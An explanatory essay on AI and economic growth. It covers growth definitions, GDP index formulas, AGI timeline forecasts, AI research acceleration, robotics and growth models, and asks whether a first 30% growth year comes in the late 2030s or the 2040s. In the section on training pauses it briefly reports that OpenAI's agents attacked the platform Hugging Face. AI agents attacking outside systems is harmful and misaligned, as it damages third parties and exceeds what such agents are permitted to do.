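# Whether a first year of 30% GDP growth is likelier in the late 2030s or the 2040s

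## What counts as a year of 30% growth

In the economics of artificial intelligence, explosive growth means output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. The argument for expecting it is that growth is limited by the supply of workers, which an economy can't build the way it builds machines. If AI systems, with robots for physical work, could do nearly all paid work, that limit would disappear, and they could help build more of themselves. Some forecasters find this persuasive and expect the first such year within a few decades, while many economists expect no such year at all. Those who do expect one disagree about whether it will come in the late 2030s (the five years from 2035 to 2039) or the 2040s (the ten years from 2040 to 2049).

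Much of that disagreement is about the *capability date*, when AI could do nearly all paid work as well and as cheaply as people, and the *deployment lag*, the time from then until output jumps. Part of it is about definitions, because two people who expect the same future can still name different decades if they mean different things by "30% growth" or "likelier".

### Definitions and arithmetic

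Real GDP (gross domestic product) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of GDP across all countries. The usual source for the 30% threshold is Davidson (2021), a report by a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* defines explosive growth as GWP growing by more than 30% a year and asks whether it could happen by 2100. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra used a looser range, 20–30%, for what she called transformative AI. If the growth rate doubled every two years, it would rise from 20% to 30% in about fourteen months, but if it levelled off at 25%, it would fall within Cotra's range without ever reaching Davidson's threshold.

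A *growth spike* is the first year in which real output is more than 30% higher than in any earlier year. One such year is enough. The prediction-market site Manifold has a question with almost the same wording, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, which requires gross world product in one year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year.

At 30% a year, output doubles in

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.3} \approx 2.6 \text{ years},$$

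against roughly 23 years at 3%, which is about the rate at which the world economy has grown since 1900. One year at 30% holds nearly nine years of growth at 3%. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson gave a feel for the pace with the electrification of Britain and the United States, which ran from about 1880 to 1950: ten times faster, it would have taken seven years.

Compounding makes the long run strange very quickly. Ten years at 30% multiply output by almost 14. The economist Philip Trammell, in an interview with the research institute Epoch AI, worked out that 25 years multiply it by about 700, or by about 1,800 if the 30% compounds continuously instead of once a year. (A continuous rate of 30% is really 35% a year, so it pays to check which one a growth model uses.)

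The way annual growth is measured can also move the first year of 30% growth from the late 2030s into the 2040s. Annual growth compares average GDP in one calendar year with the average for the year before, so the figure mostly reflects the pace of growth around the start of the year. If growth is accelerating steadily and the pace passes 30% in the spring of 2039, the official figure for 2039 will still be below 30%, and the first year above it will be 2040.

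### What has grown this fast before

The world economy has never come close to growing 30% in a year. In the World Bank's annual series, which begins in 1961, world output grew by less than 7% every year. Figures for the 1950s are only reconstructions. Angus Maddison estimated that world growth averaged just under 5% a year between 1950 and 1973.

Individual countries have grown faster. The fastest year in the US national accounts is 1942, at about 19%, when the government converted an economy with idle workers and factories to war production. China's best year since its market reforms of 1978 was 1984, at about 15%. The official figures for a few years under Mao are higher, around 20% at most, but some of those years followed political upheavals that had cut output, and economists trust the numbers less. Growth in the US in 1942 and China in 1984 was about two-thirds and half of the 30%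 threshold, respectively.

Guyana's real GDP grew by more than 60% in 2022, well above the 30% threshold, as new offshore oil fields began producing in a country of about 800,000 people. The rest of its economy grew by more than 11%. The increase in output was real, but it is almost no evidence about AI, because a small country can multiply its output by selling one newly found resource to other countries, while the world as a whole has no outside buyers.

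Forecasts of 30% growth refer either to the world or to a large leading economy such as the United States, and the two could reach 30% in quite different years. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, but only about 15% at purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in price levels between countries. If the rest of the world kept growing at 3%, US output would have to more than double in a single year to raise world output by 30% at market exchange rates, and nearly triple to do so at purchasing power parity. One country could easily reach 30% before the world does, and years before if the technology spread slowly. The Manifold question can be resolved using figures from either the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund, although the Bank's headline figure for world growth uses market exchange rates and the Fund's uses purchasing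 power parity.

The words "above every earlier year" exclude recoveries. Libya's output fell by at least half in the civil war of 2011 and nearly doubled in 2012 on the World Bank's figures, but it was still below its 2010 level. The US economy grew at an annualised rate of more than 30% in the third quarter of 2020 because it had just collapsed. World output also rebounded, though less sharply, and a commenter under *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* estimated that its growth in 2021 shrinks to 2.6% when measured from the peak before the pandemic. Without this clause, a bad enough war or pandemic would make a year of 30% growth more likely, and a forecast about AI surely shouldn't count that kind of growth.

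### Four meanings of "likelier"

Suppose a forecaster gives a growth spike a 12% chance of coming before 2035, 20% in the late 2030s, 24% in the 2040s, 4% after that, and 40% never. This forecaster thinks the spike is likelier to come in the 2040s than in the late 2030s, but the 2040s are also twice as long.

The first year of 30% growth is more likely to fall in the 2040s (24%) than in the late 2030s (20%). But the late 2030s cover only five years, so each of those years averages 4%, compared with 2.4% for each year of the 2040s. The median date is 2047, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. If we assume that such a year does happen, the median moves to 2039. The probability that it ever happens is 60%, so the halfway point is then 30%.

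Under the same set of beliefs, two readings favour the late 2030s and two favour the 2040s. The first two give different answers only because the periods differ in length. If probability is spread evenly over the years, the 2040s are twice as likely as the late 2030s. The late 2030s have the higher total only if each of their years is more than twice as probable as a year in the 2040s.

The gap between the two medians comes from the chance of "never", and it causes more confusion in practice. An economist who gives a spike a 30% chance of ever happening has no unconditional median date for it, because the cumulative probability never reaches 50%. The same economist can still have a conditional median, even an early one, since "probably not, but if so then soon" is a coherent view. That conditional date and someone else's unconditional median answer different questions, so they shouldn't be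 compared directly. The plain meaning of "which period is likelier" is which period has the higher total probability, and any other reading needs a label.

### How the index moves the date

Statisticians observe the prices and quantities of many goods and have to combine the quantities into one growth rate for real GDP. For small changes, the natural way is to average the goods' growth rates, weighting each by its share of spending. A good with 20% of spending that grows by 1% adds 0.2 percentage points to total growth. When a quantity changes a lot within the year, the result depends on whether the weights are last year's, this year's, or something in between.

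For example, suppose one good accounts for 10% of all spending. Over a year, its quantity rises tenfold and its price falls to a tenth, so its share of spending stays at 10%. The prices and quantities of all other goods stay the same. Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be a good's quantities in the two years, and $s_0$ and $s_1$ its shares of spending.

A Laspeyres index values both years' quantities at last year's prices:

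$$L = \sum s_0 \frac{q_1}{q_0} = 0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9.$$

Measured growth is 90%. A Paasche index values them at this year's prices, when the good is cheap, and gives

$$P = \frac{1}{\sum s_1 \, q_0/q_1} = \frac{1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 1.10,$$

or 10%. A Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two, $\sqrt{LP} \approx 1.44$, so growth is 44%. A Törnqvist index multiplies the quantity ratios together, each raised to the power of its average spending share:

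$$T = \prod \left(\frac{q_1}{q_0}\right)^{(s_0+s_1)/2} = 10^{0.1} \approx 1.26.$$

That is 26%, and no spike.

Statistical offices use different index formulas to measure real GDP. The United States and Canada use chained Fisher indexes. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia use chained Laspeyres indexes ("chained" means the weights are updated every year). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses Törnqvist indexes in its productivity statistics, but no major economy uses one for its headline GDP. China has long valued output at the prices of a fixed base year, which it replaces every five years.

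Using fixed base-year prices would make growth figures useless during an economic explosion. If the good in the example again becomes ten times as plentiful in the second year, and its price again falls to a tenth, a chained Laspeyres index shows another 90% growth. At the original year's prices, growth is 474%, because the good is now abundant but still valued at the price it had when it was scarce. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis gave up the fixed-base method in the 1990s for this sort of reason. A comment under the essay *What do GDP growth curves really mean* quotes the bureau's 1995 explanation, which attributed the problem to "the spectacular fall in computer prices".

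The choice of formula matters less, though, if the index is chained more often or the change is slower. If the tenfold rise happens evenly through the year and the index is chained every quarter, the Laspeyres figure drops to 35% and the Fisher figure to 27%, while Törnqvist stays at 26%. If the same rise is spread over five years, even annual Laspeyres growth is only about 6% a year. The formulas diverge when enormous changes happen between one set of weights and the next. A growth explosion would consist of such changes, so the choice of formula could plausibly move the first official 30% year by a year or two, which could be enough to change the decade it falls in.

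All of this assumes that statisticians notice that the good has become ten times as plentiful. They would notice with apples, but the amount of an AI service is hard to define. Spending on the good in the example did not change, so an office that inferred output from revenue and missed the fall in price would report zero growth. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three economists at the US Federal Reserve, warns that falling prices can distort measures of services output that are inferred from revenue. The standard remedy is hedonic adjustment, which prices a product by its characteristics, so that a better computer at the same price counts as more output. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) describes the method and explains that it matters now because spending on AI is rising fast and what that spending buys is rising much faster.

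City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction* reports one historical estimate that American consumption of goods grew 10.3-fold between 1900 and 1990 on existing price indexes and 39-fold after adjustment for quality. These figures correspond to annual growth of 2.6% and 4.2%, so failing to adjust for quality understated growth by about one and a half percentage points a year. An error of that size couldn't hide 30% growth, but it might not stay that small if products changed ten times as fast.

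### What real GDP misses

People often complain that GDP leaves out things that matter, such as free services. Nakamura (2020) argues that the benefits of online information largely bypass GDP and go straight to consumers. If AI models provided free medical advice that people used to pay for, measured output could even fall. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, accepts this kind of complaint but thinks such omissions can be fixed. Researchers can ask people how much money they would want in exchange for giving up a free product, then add those amounts to GDP. Others have tried something similar for unpaid household work such as cooking.

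His own objection is more fundamental, and no survey would fix it. Real GDP behaves like a proper quantity only if everyone has the same tastes and those tastes are homothetic, meaning that people divide their budgets in the same proportions whether they are rich or poor. But a starving person spends nearly everything on food, while a billionaire spends only a tiny share. When tastes depend on income, new goods can lower measured growth while making everyone better off.

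In Trammell's simplest example, an economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of string quartets grows by 1% a year. Food output still grows by 5% a year, so people have the same food as they would have had without the quartets, and music as well. But as food becomes abundant, they spend a growing share of their money on music. GDP growth is an average weighted by spending, so it falls from 5% towards 1%. If the quartets then disappear, GDP drops further. The economy ends up with the same amount of food as if quartets had never existed but a lower real GDP, because of the order in which things happened.

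A second model takes this to its limit. It has an endless series of goods, and each in turn becomes so cheap to make that people can have unlimited amounts for free. By the time a good reaches that point, people have moved all their spending on it to goods that are still scarce, and measured growth stays constant forever even as the output of one product after another explodes. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can have as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, and people spend their money on new books instead.

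So full automation does not logically imply 30% GDP growth. In the interview with Epoch AI, Trammell said it would be "pretty weird" if the new-goods problem held growth near its current level indefinitely. He found it easier to believe that measured growth might stay unimpressive for a while when the world already looked remarkably different. In the later essay, he gives about a one-in-three chance that some good in fixed supply permanently limits growth to ten times today's rate or less. If machines make everything and no such good gets in the way, he still gives a one-in-four chance that growth peaks no higher than that. This second possibility has about a one-in-six chance overall, which covers new goods along with everything else he is unsure of. For a forecaster who otherwise expects a spike, the new-goods problem is a reason to lower the probability and push the date back somewhat,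 but not to abandon the forecast.

There is also a reply, which is that an explosion need not begin with consumers. A chip, a robot or a power station counts in GDP in the year somebody builds it, however people later spend the income it generates. One can already see this happening on a small scale. Fortune (2025) reported a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 and 92% of its growth. (Furman did not think growth would otherwise have been nil. Lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half of the loss.)

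"Counted at once" needs a qualification, because GDP records what a country produces and the United States imports much of its AI hardware. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports the Federal Reserve economists' estimate that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to annualised US growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. In the last quarter of 2025, subtracting imports cut the contribution from 0.75 points to 0.14. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, found the same pattern in data from earlier in 2025 and calculated that the services sold by new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as building them has.

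Statisticians probably miss some of the domestic part too. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had added 160 billion dollars to US output since 2022, of which official GDP included 45 billion (Fortune, 2025). The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* estimates that US GDP would be about 0.4% higher if the official data fully included capital spending by the five largest data-centre builders. These omissions are large relative to what AI has added so far, but trivial compared with 30% growth.

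Imports are not a problem for the world total, because a server imported from Taiwan to Virginia lowers US net exports but raises Taiwan's output, and GWP includes both. The investment reply is therefore stronger for a world spike than for an American one. It also matters for timing. Trammell's effect depends on what people choose to consume once old goods are abundant, whereas the early stage of an explosion, if there is one, would consist largely of machines building more machines. New consumer goods are therefore least likely to hide growth above 30% in the first year it occurs.

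## When AI could do most human work

Because the supply of workers limits growth, every forecast of a growth spike implies a date for capable AI, even if the forecaster doesn't state one. But if the last human tasks were small, or firms found ways to skip them, output could jump before AI could do nearly all paid work, and the deployment lag would be negative. Capable AI might also not be enough to cause a spike. When Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both then researchers at Epoch AI, compared their expectations in March 2025, Barnett was only 70–80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would push growth above 30%.

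### Three milestones

People who forecast "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) may have any of three milestones in mind, and each supports a different argument about growth.

AI that automates AI research would improve its successors with little human help. Arguments for a sudden "intelligence explosion" depend only on this ability. But AI laboratories employ a tiny fraction of the workforce, so automating them would add almost nothing to GDP directly. It matters for growth because it could let AI do other kinds of work sooner.

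AI that can do any remote job could do all the work people do on a computer, from bookkeeping to theoretical physics. The argument that automated scientists would speed up technology in every industry depends on such AI, though someone would still have to run the experiments. Work that can be done remotely is also less than half of the economy. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that Americans could do 37% of jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of wages.

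The capability date, strictly defined, is when AI with robots can do nearly all paid work. The argument that machines could replace workers and then build more machines requires this capability, because building machines takes physical work in mines and factories and on construction sites.

### What forecasters expect

The shortest timelines with published reasoning come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. Its forecasts start with the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

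In August the AI Futures Project added a simple way to get such a date. Suppose AI makes programmers *u* times as fast, and the gain *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a speed-up of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 at the automated coder. The time remaining is then

$$t = 5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

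which gives May 2028. A doubling time of three and a half months gives late 2027 and one of seven months gives early 2029. The starting value is soft too, since the evidence he considered ran from 1.04 (the low end of an experiment) to 4 (a survey of Anthropic's own staff). The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, put only 80% on an automated coder by January 2035, so even within this group there was a one-in-five chance that AI would still need human programmers then.

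The group's dates moved sharply in November, after the evaluation organisation METR published a report on how fast Anthropic is improving its models. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without it. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as METR's report implied. Most of their new extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but several depend on METR's estimate for Anthropic alone, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks the same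 evidence supports a somewhat lower chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, a little under 50%.

Other forecasters are predicting different milestones. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November, according to Inc. Russia. He usually defines AGI as AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is well below the level of the best experts. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median prediction of about 1,900 forecasters in late July 2026 was that the "first general AI system" would arrive in October 2032. To qualify, a system must pass as human in a long conversation with judges trying to unmask it, do well on exam and programming questions, and assemble a model car from instructions. The model car test requires a robot, but passing a fixed set of tests is much easier than doing every job.

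The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's definition of AGI as AI that beats a top-tenth professional at 90% of non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert expects it in 2050, given that it arrives before 2100. The panel's median chance of arrival by then is 80%, so the unconditional median is later still, at the date by which the panel thinks 62.5% of the conditional probability has passed. (Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which predicts "AGI 2027" and doesn't define it, so nobody can score the prediction.)

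Wesney (2026), in *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI*, thinks most of the spread in forecasts comes from definitions, and cites surveys in which the median moves by some seventy years when the question changes from all tasks to all occupations. The best-known example is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, with a median of 2047 for machines that beat people at every task and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. But because occupations consist of tasks, a machine that beats people at every task could take over nearly every job, and the two dates should almost coincide. The gap therefore reflects how people answer surveys more than a difference between two technologies.

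The best comparison is between forecasts of nearly the same milestone. Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI will match the best experts at virtually all cognitive work. That milestone is at least as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's, yet they expect it more than twenty years sooner than the Institute's forecasters do. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and they made it six months later, with newer evidence. Those differences might explain a few years of the gap, but most of the rest is real disagreement. Definitions do explain most of the gap between an automated coder in 2028 and Metaculus's 2032, and they matter a great deal to anyone who reads a date for automated research as a date for the whole economy.

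Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting tournaments) had predicted far too little progress, AI experts somewhat too little, and AI company leaders slightly too much. That is a good reason to move the 2050 median earlier, though perhaps not by decades, because the predictions he scored covered short-term AI progress, which is easier to predict than when AI will be able to do everyone's job.

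### What the measurements show in late 2026

For years the standard measure was METR's task horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time or, on a stricter version, 80% of the time. The 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to about four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. But METR has few tasks long enough to challenge newer models. In May 2026 it warned that horizons above 16 hours at 50% success were unreliable, and Mythos Preview had already reached that limit. Even a perfect measurement wouldn't settle when AI could do most human work because, as the AI Futures Project concedes, nobody knows how long a horizon a model would need to replace a programmer, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

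AI looks less capable when judged by its work inside the laboratories. According to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The November edition reports that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight. Some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Agents succeeded at monitoring training runs 79% of the time, but at writing code for the systems that serve models only 25% of the time.

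The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from such figures that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. An extrapolation of METR's trend suggests tasks 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the discrepancy arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who already knows the code might be up to ten times faster. The rest seems to come from the messiness of real work. OpenAI's agents complete roughly half of three-hour tasks but are dependable only on tasks about a tenth as long. A researcher who checks the results can get a lot out of such an agent, but a firm can't yet rely on it to do a job unsupervised.

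METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which shifted forecasts in November, draws on eleven weeks inside the company. Its main finding is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a ratio of 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

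If that is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but wasn't involved in the report, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. METR is confident that the growth of computing power did not accelerate, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the labour speed-up must be the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates a labour speed-up of about ten times. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure of about twelve for their own speed-up in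 informal polls, although METR regards those polls as very weak evidence.

There are good reasons to doubt the doubling. METR's ratio drops to 1.4 when it includes models from every developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Naam notes that some of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with rivals. OpenAI's similar index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the whole frontier since late 2024, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only 17% faster. Since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found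 most informative, outsiders can't check which reading is better. AI is very probably speeding up AI research already, but the 2027 forecasts depend on that speed-up compounding, which is much less certain.

### Erdil and Barnett on which abilities matter

In their 2025 conversation, Ege Erdil and Barnett agreed that most of AI's economic value would come from ordinary work. They rejected Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's picture of "a country of geniuses in a data center", partly because the economy spends so little on biologists and mathematicians. Erdil argued that mathematics is one input to a process with perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks, so automating it alone would change little.

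They disagreed about how soon AI would become competent at the rest. Erdil saw astonishing progress in mathematics and programming but much slower progress in agency, by which he meant carrying out plans, adapting when circumstances change, and avoiding silly mistakes. For example, Claude could explain how to get through a cave in the game *Pokémon Red* but then spent 72 hours stuck in it. In another test, the instructions implied that a password had to be in the last of a row of numbered files, but models that could solve hard mathematics problems opened files at random. Erdil saw no trend in agency that he could extrapolate, so he fell back on a very wide range of guesses about how much computation the problem might need.

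Barnett argued that AI was mastering one whole domain after another: game-playing in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and mathematical reasoning as they spoke. If three or four domains remained, he reasoned, AI might be 10 to 15 years from doing everything. Erdil replied that progress in those three domains had come while training compute grew about a billionfold, or nine orders of magnitude, and that nothing like that could happen again soon. A little later, in the Dwarkesh Patel podcast interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, his colleague Tamay Besiroglu estimated that compute could grow by perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude before the spending became a sizeable share of world output. At three orders of magnitude per domain, that is enough for one more. Erdil did expect AI to master another domain by 2030, but he guessed it wouldn't be agency.

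Their timelines for fast growth differed correspondingly, by a factor of two or three. Erdil told Barnett that AI able to do any remote job was "maybe 30 years" away, which means about 2055, but he told Patel around 2045. He gave both interviews in the same spring, which shows how loosely he held the number.

Revenue is the easiest part to test, and Erdil called his misjudgement of it his most informative mistake. In 2023 he guessed that leading laboratories might have revenue of $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years. By August 2026, press reports put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion and OpenAI's above $40 billion, so together they had passed the top of his range in under three years. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold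 in 2025, and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Both men had expected growth to slow as the companies got bigger. Still, $100 billion is less than 0.2% of what workers worldwide are paid, and very fast growth from a small base is compatible with either man's timeline.

Erdil said that a clear and rapid trend on a measure he could trust would change his mind about agency. OpenAI's success rates on tasks of four to eight hours come close to that. They nearly tripled in seven months, although OpenAI measures them itself and they cover only its own research. Pokémon is now a weaker example, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, with software that helped it read the screen. Barnett's view of the pace has held up better.

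Erdil was right about mathematics, though. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude. According to Inc. Russia, it passed technical checks within a week, although the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, has not yet accepted it. If the proof is correct, AI will have helped solve the most famous open problem in mathematics while the economy was growing at an ordinary rate.

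Whether AI can do a piece of work now seems to depend on how easy the result is to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years, provided the results are easy to verify and the work needs few new ideas. For a 90% success rate, the predicted task length drops to hours or days. Easily checked work suits training because a computer can score millions of attempts. Much ordinary work can't be scored that way. It takes months, for example, to learn whether a manager made a good hire.

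Both thought the chance of transformative AI was concentrated in the early years, because training compute can't keep growing at its recent rate for more than about ten years. Erdil gave a 15% chance of AI matching the human brain by 2030, even though his median was decades away. If they are right, and AI still can't do most remote work by the mid-2030s, the chance in each later year should be lower. That would reduce the advantage the 2040s have from being twice as long as the late 2030s.

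### Robots

Erdil's general reason for expecting AI to acquire ordinary abilities last applies most strongly to physical work. When people differ enormously at a skill, evolution probably hasn't optimised it much. Computers needed something like a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and better software to go from the level of an average club chess player to that of a world champion, although the two players' brains are about the same size. Nearly everyone can use a fork or tighten a screw, which suggests that evolution has refined those skills for a very long time and that they will be hard to automate. This is a version of Moravec's paradox. Barnett accepted the argument and proposed assembling IKEA furniture as a test.

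Robots also lack training data. Language models learned from the internet, but no comparable archive of manual work exists. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, showed in April 2025 that this is less limiting than it sounds. Its model π0.5 tidied kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes after training that included only about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework, along with data from other robots and the web. In November 2025 a successor made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. The company chose these tasks and ran the demonstrations itself. In a public competition that ended the same autumn, the winning team scored 26%, including partial credit, on 50 simulated household chores. Robots have almost certainly improved since, but they had a long way to go.

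Robots can take many years to get from a successful demonstration to public use. Six driverless cars finished a course through mock city streets in a US government competition in 2007, but Waymo didn't offer the public rides without a safety driver until 2020, and then only in one part of Phoenix. Mistakes usually matter less in a warehouse or a kitchen than on the road. Robotics may also benefit from large numbers of AIs doing the research, which driverless cars never had. So if AI can do any remote job, a rough guess is that robots might gain the skills needed for nearly all paid work two to ten years later. That doesn't include the time factories would need to build the robots in huge numbers.

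Adding that to Lifland and colleagues' dates puts the capability date between about 2030 and the late 2030s. Adding it to the median of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts the capability date in the 2050s, too late for a first year of 30% growth in the late 2030s or the 2040s unless growth reaches that rate well before full automation.

### Training pauses

Lifland and colleagues assume in their dates that nobody slows AI down on purpose, but in 2026 some companies did. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. In late September it stopped training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. These pauses probably slowed research only slightly. Spending on coding agents by OpenAI's median researcher rose by 62% between September and October, so research there clearly continued, and METR's estimate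 of doubled progress at Anthropic covers a year in which Anthropic also interrupted some of its training. When one company stops, any rivals close behind also keep advancing the frontier. Together, the pauses so far have perhaps delayed the capability date by a few weeks.

In an essay of 12 September, Amodei asked for something larger, "an extra year or two". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes the essay as a call for safety measures to catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

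A slowdown that lasts *T* years and cuts progress to a fraction *f* of its normal speed delays progress by *T*(1 − *f*) years, so two years at half speed cause a one-year delay. Companies could make up some of that time afterwards, because they would keep installing chips during the slowdown and could train larger models as soon as it ended. If they recovered a third of the lost time, Amodei's extra year or two would delay AI that can do any remote job by about 8 to 16 months. The capability date could be delayed by less, since work on robot hardware and robot data collection might continue throughout.

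With the US president opposed, a coordinated slowdown on that scale has perhaps a one-in-three chance, so it adds only three to five months to the average delay. A much longer halt is less likely but matters about as much. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and even a 5% chance of a ten-year halt would add six months. Together the two possibilities push back the expected date when AI could do most human work by about nine to eleven months, though the most likely outcome is still almost no delay.

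## How automated labour and research could bring growth to 30%

An economy can build more capital, meaning the machines, buildings, vehicles and software that people use to produce things, but not more workers. Economists often write output as

$$Y = A\,K^{1/3}L^{2/3},$$

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined. The exponents match the shares of income that capital and labour earn in rich countries, roughly one-third and two-thirds. If capital doubles while the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 26%, because each machine has half as many people to run it. But twice as many machines wear out each year. Without more workers or better technology, the economy would eventually spend all its investment on replacements, and growth would stop.

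Technology has kept growth going by making each worker more productive. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts this productivity growth at about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution.

### When machines replace workers

Now suppose machines can do all the work. Doubling the machines then doubles output, because the new ones can staff a second set of factories. Output is proportional to capital, *Y* = *K*/*v*, where *v* is the capital-output ratio: how many dollars of capital it takes to produce a dollar of output a year. If the economy invests a share *s* of its output and a fraction *δ* of its capital wears out each year, output grows at

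$$g = \frac{s}{v} - \delta.$$

With *s* = 0.3, *v* = 3 and *δ* = 0.05, which are not far from today's values for the world, growth is 5%. So replacing every worker with machines as expensive as today's capital would raise world growth by only a couple of percentage points. With *s* = 0.5 and *v* = 1.4, growth is about 31%. (If *g* is a continuous rate, *v* = 1.6 is enough for 30% a year.)

An investment rate of one-half is high but has a precedent, since China saved about half of its GDP around 2010. Automation might raise the saving rate, because more of the world's income would go to capital, and people who live off capital tend to save more than people who live off wages. Trammell and Korinek note that the saving rate could also fall, for example if retired people own most of the capital and spend it. At a saving rate of 0.3, *v* would have to drop to about 0.86.

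Three changes could together make capital more than twice as productive. Most of today's capital stock consists of buildings, which last for decades but don't produce more buildings, so an economy with a larger share of machines that make machines would have a lower *v*. Automation would also let a workshop that operates for 40 hours a week operate for 168, although oil refineries and chip factories already run around the clock. The largest gain would have to come from machine workers that cost much less than the capital human workers use today.

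Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out how cheap they would have to be. In their model, the economy can buy AI workers at a cost of *c* dollars each, along with ordinary capital for them to use. Technology stays the same throughout. Growth exceeds 30% if

$$c \le 150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}.$$

One rough estimate is that the human brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> computing operations a second. At the hardware prices of the time, that much computing power cost about $15,000. If AI software could match the brain's efficiency, the condition for explosive growth would hold without better technology at a saving rate of 20%, which many countries exceed.

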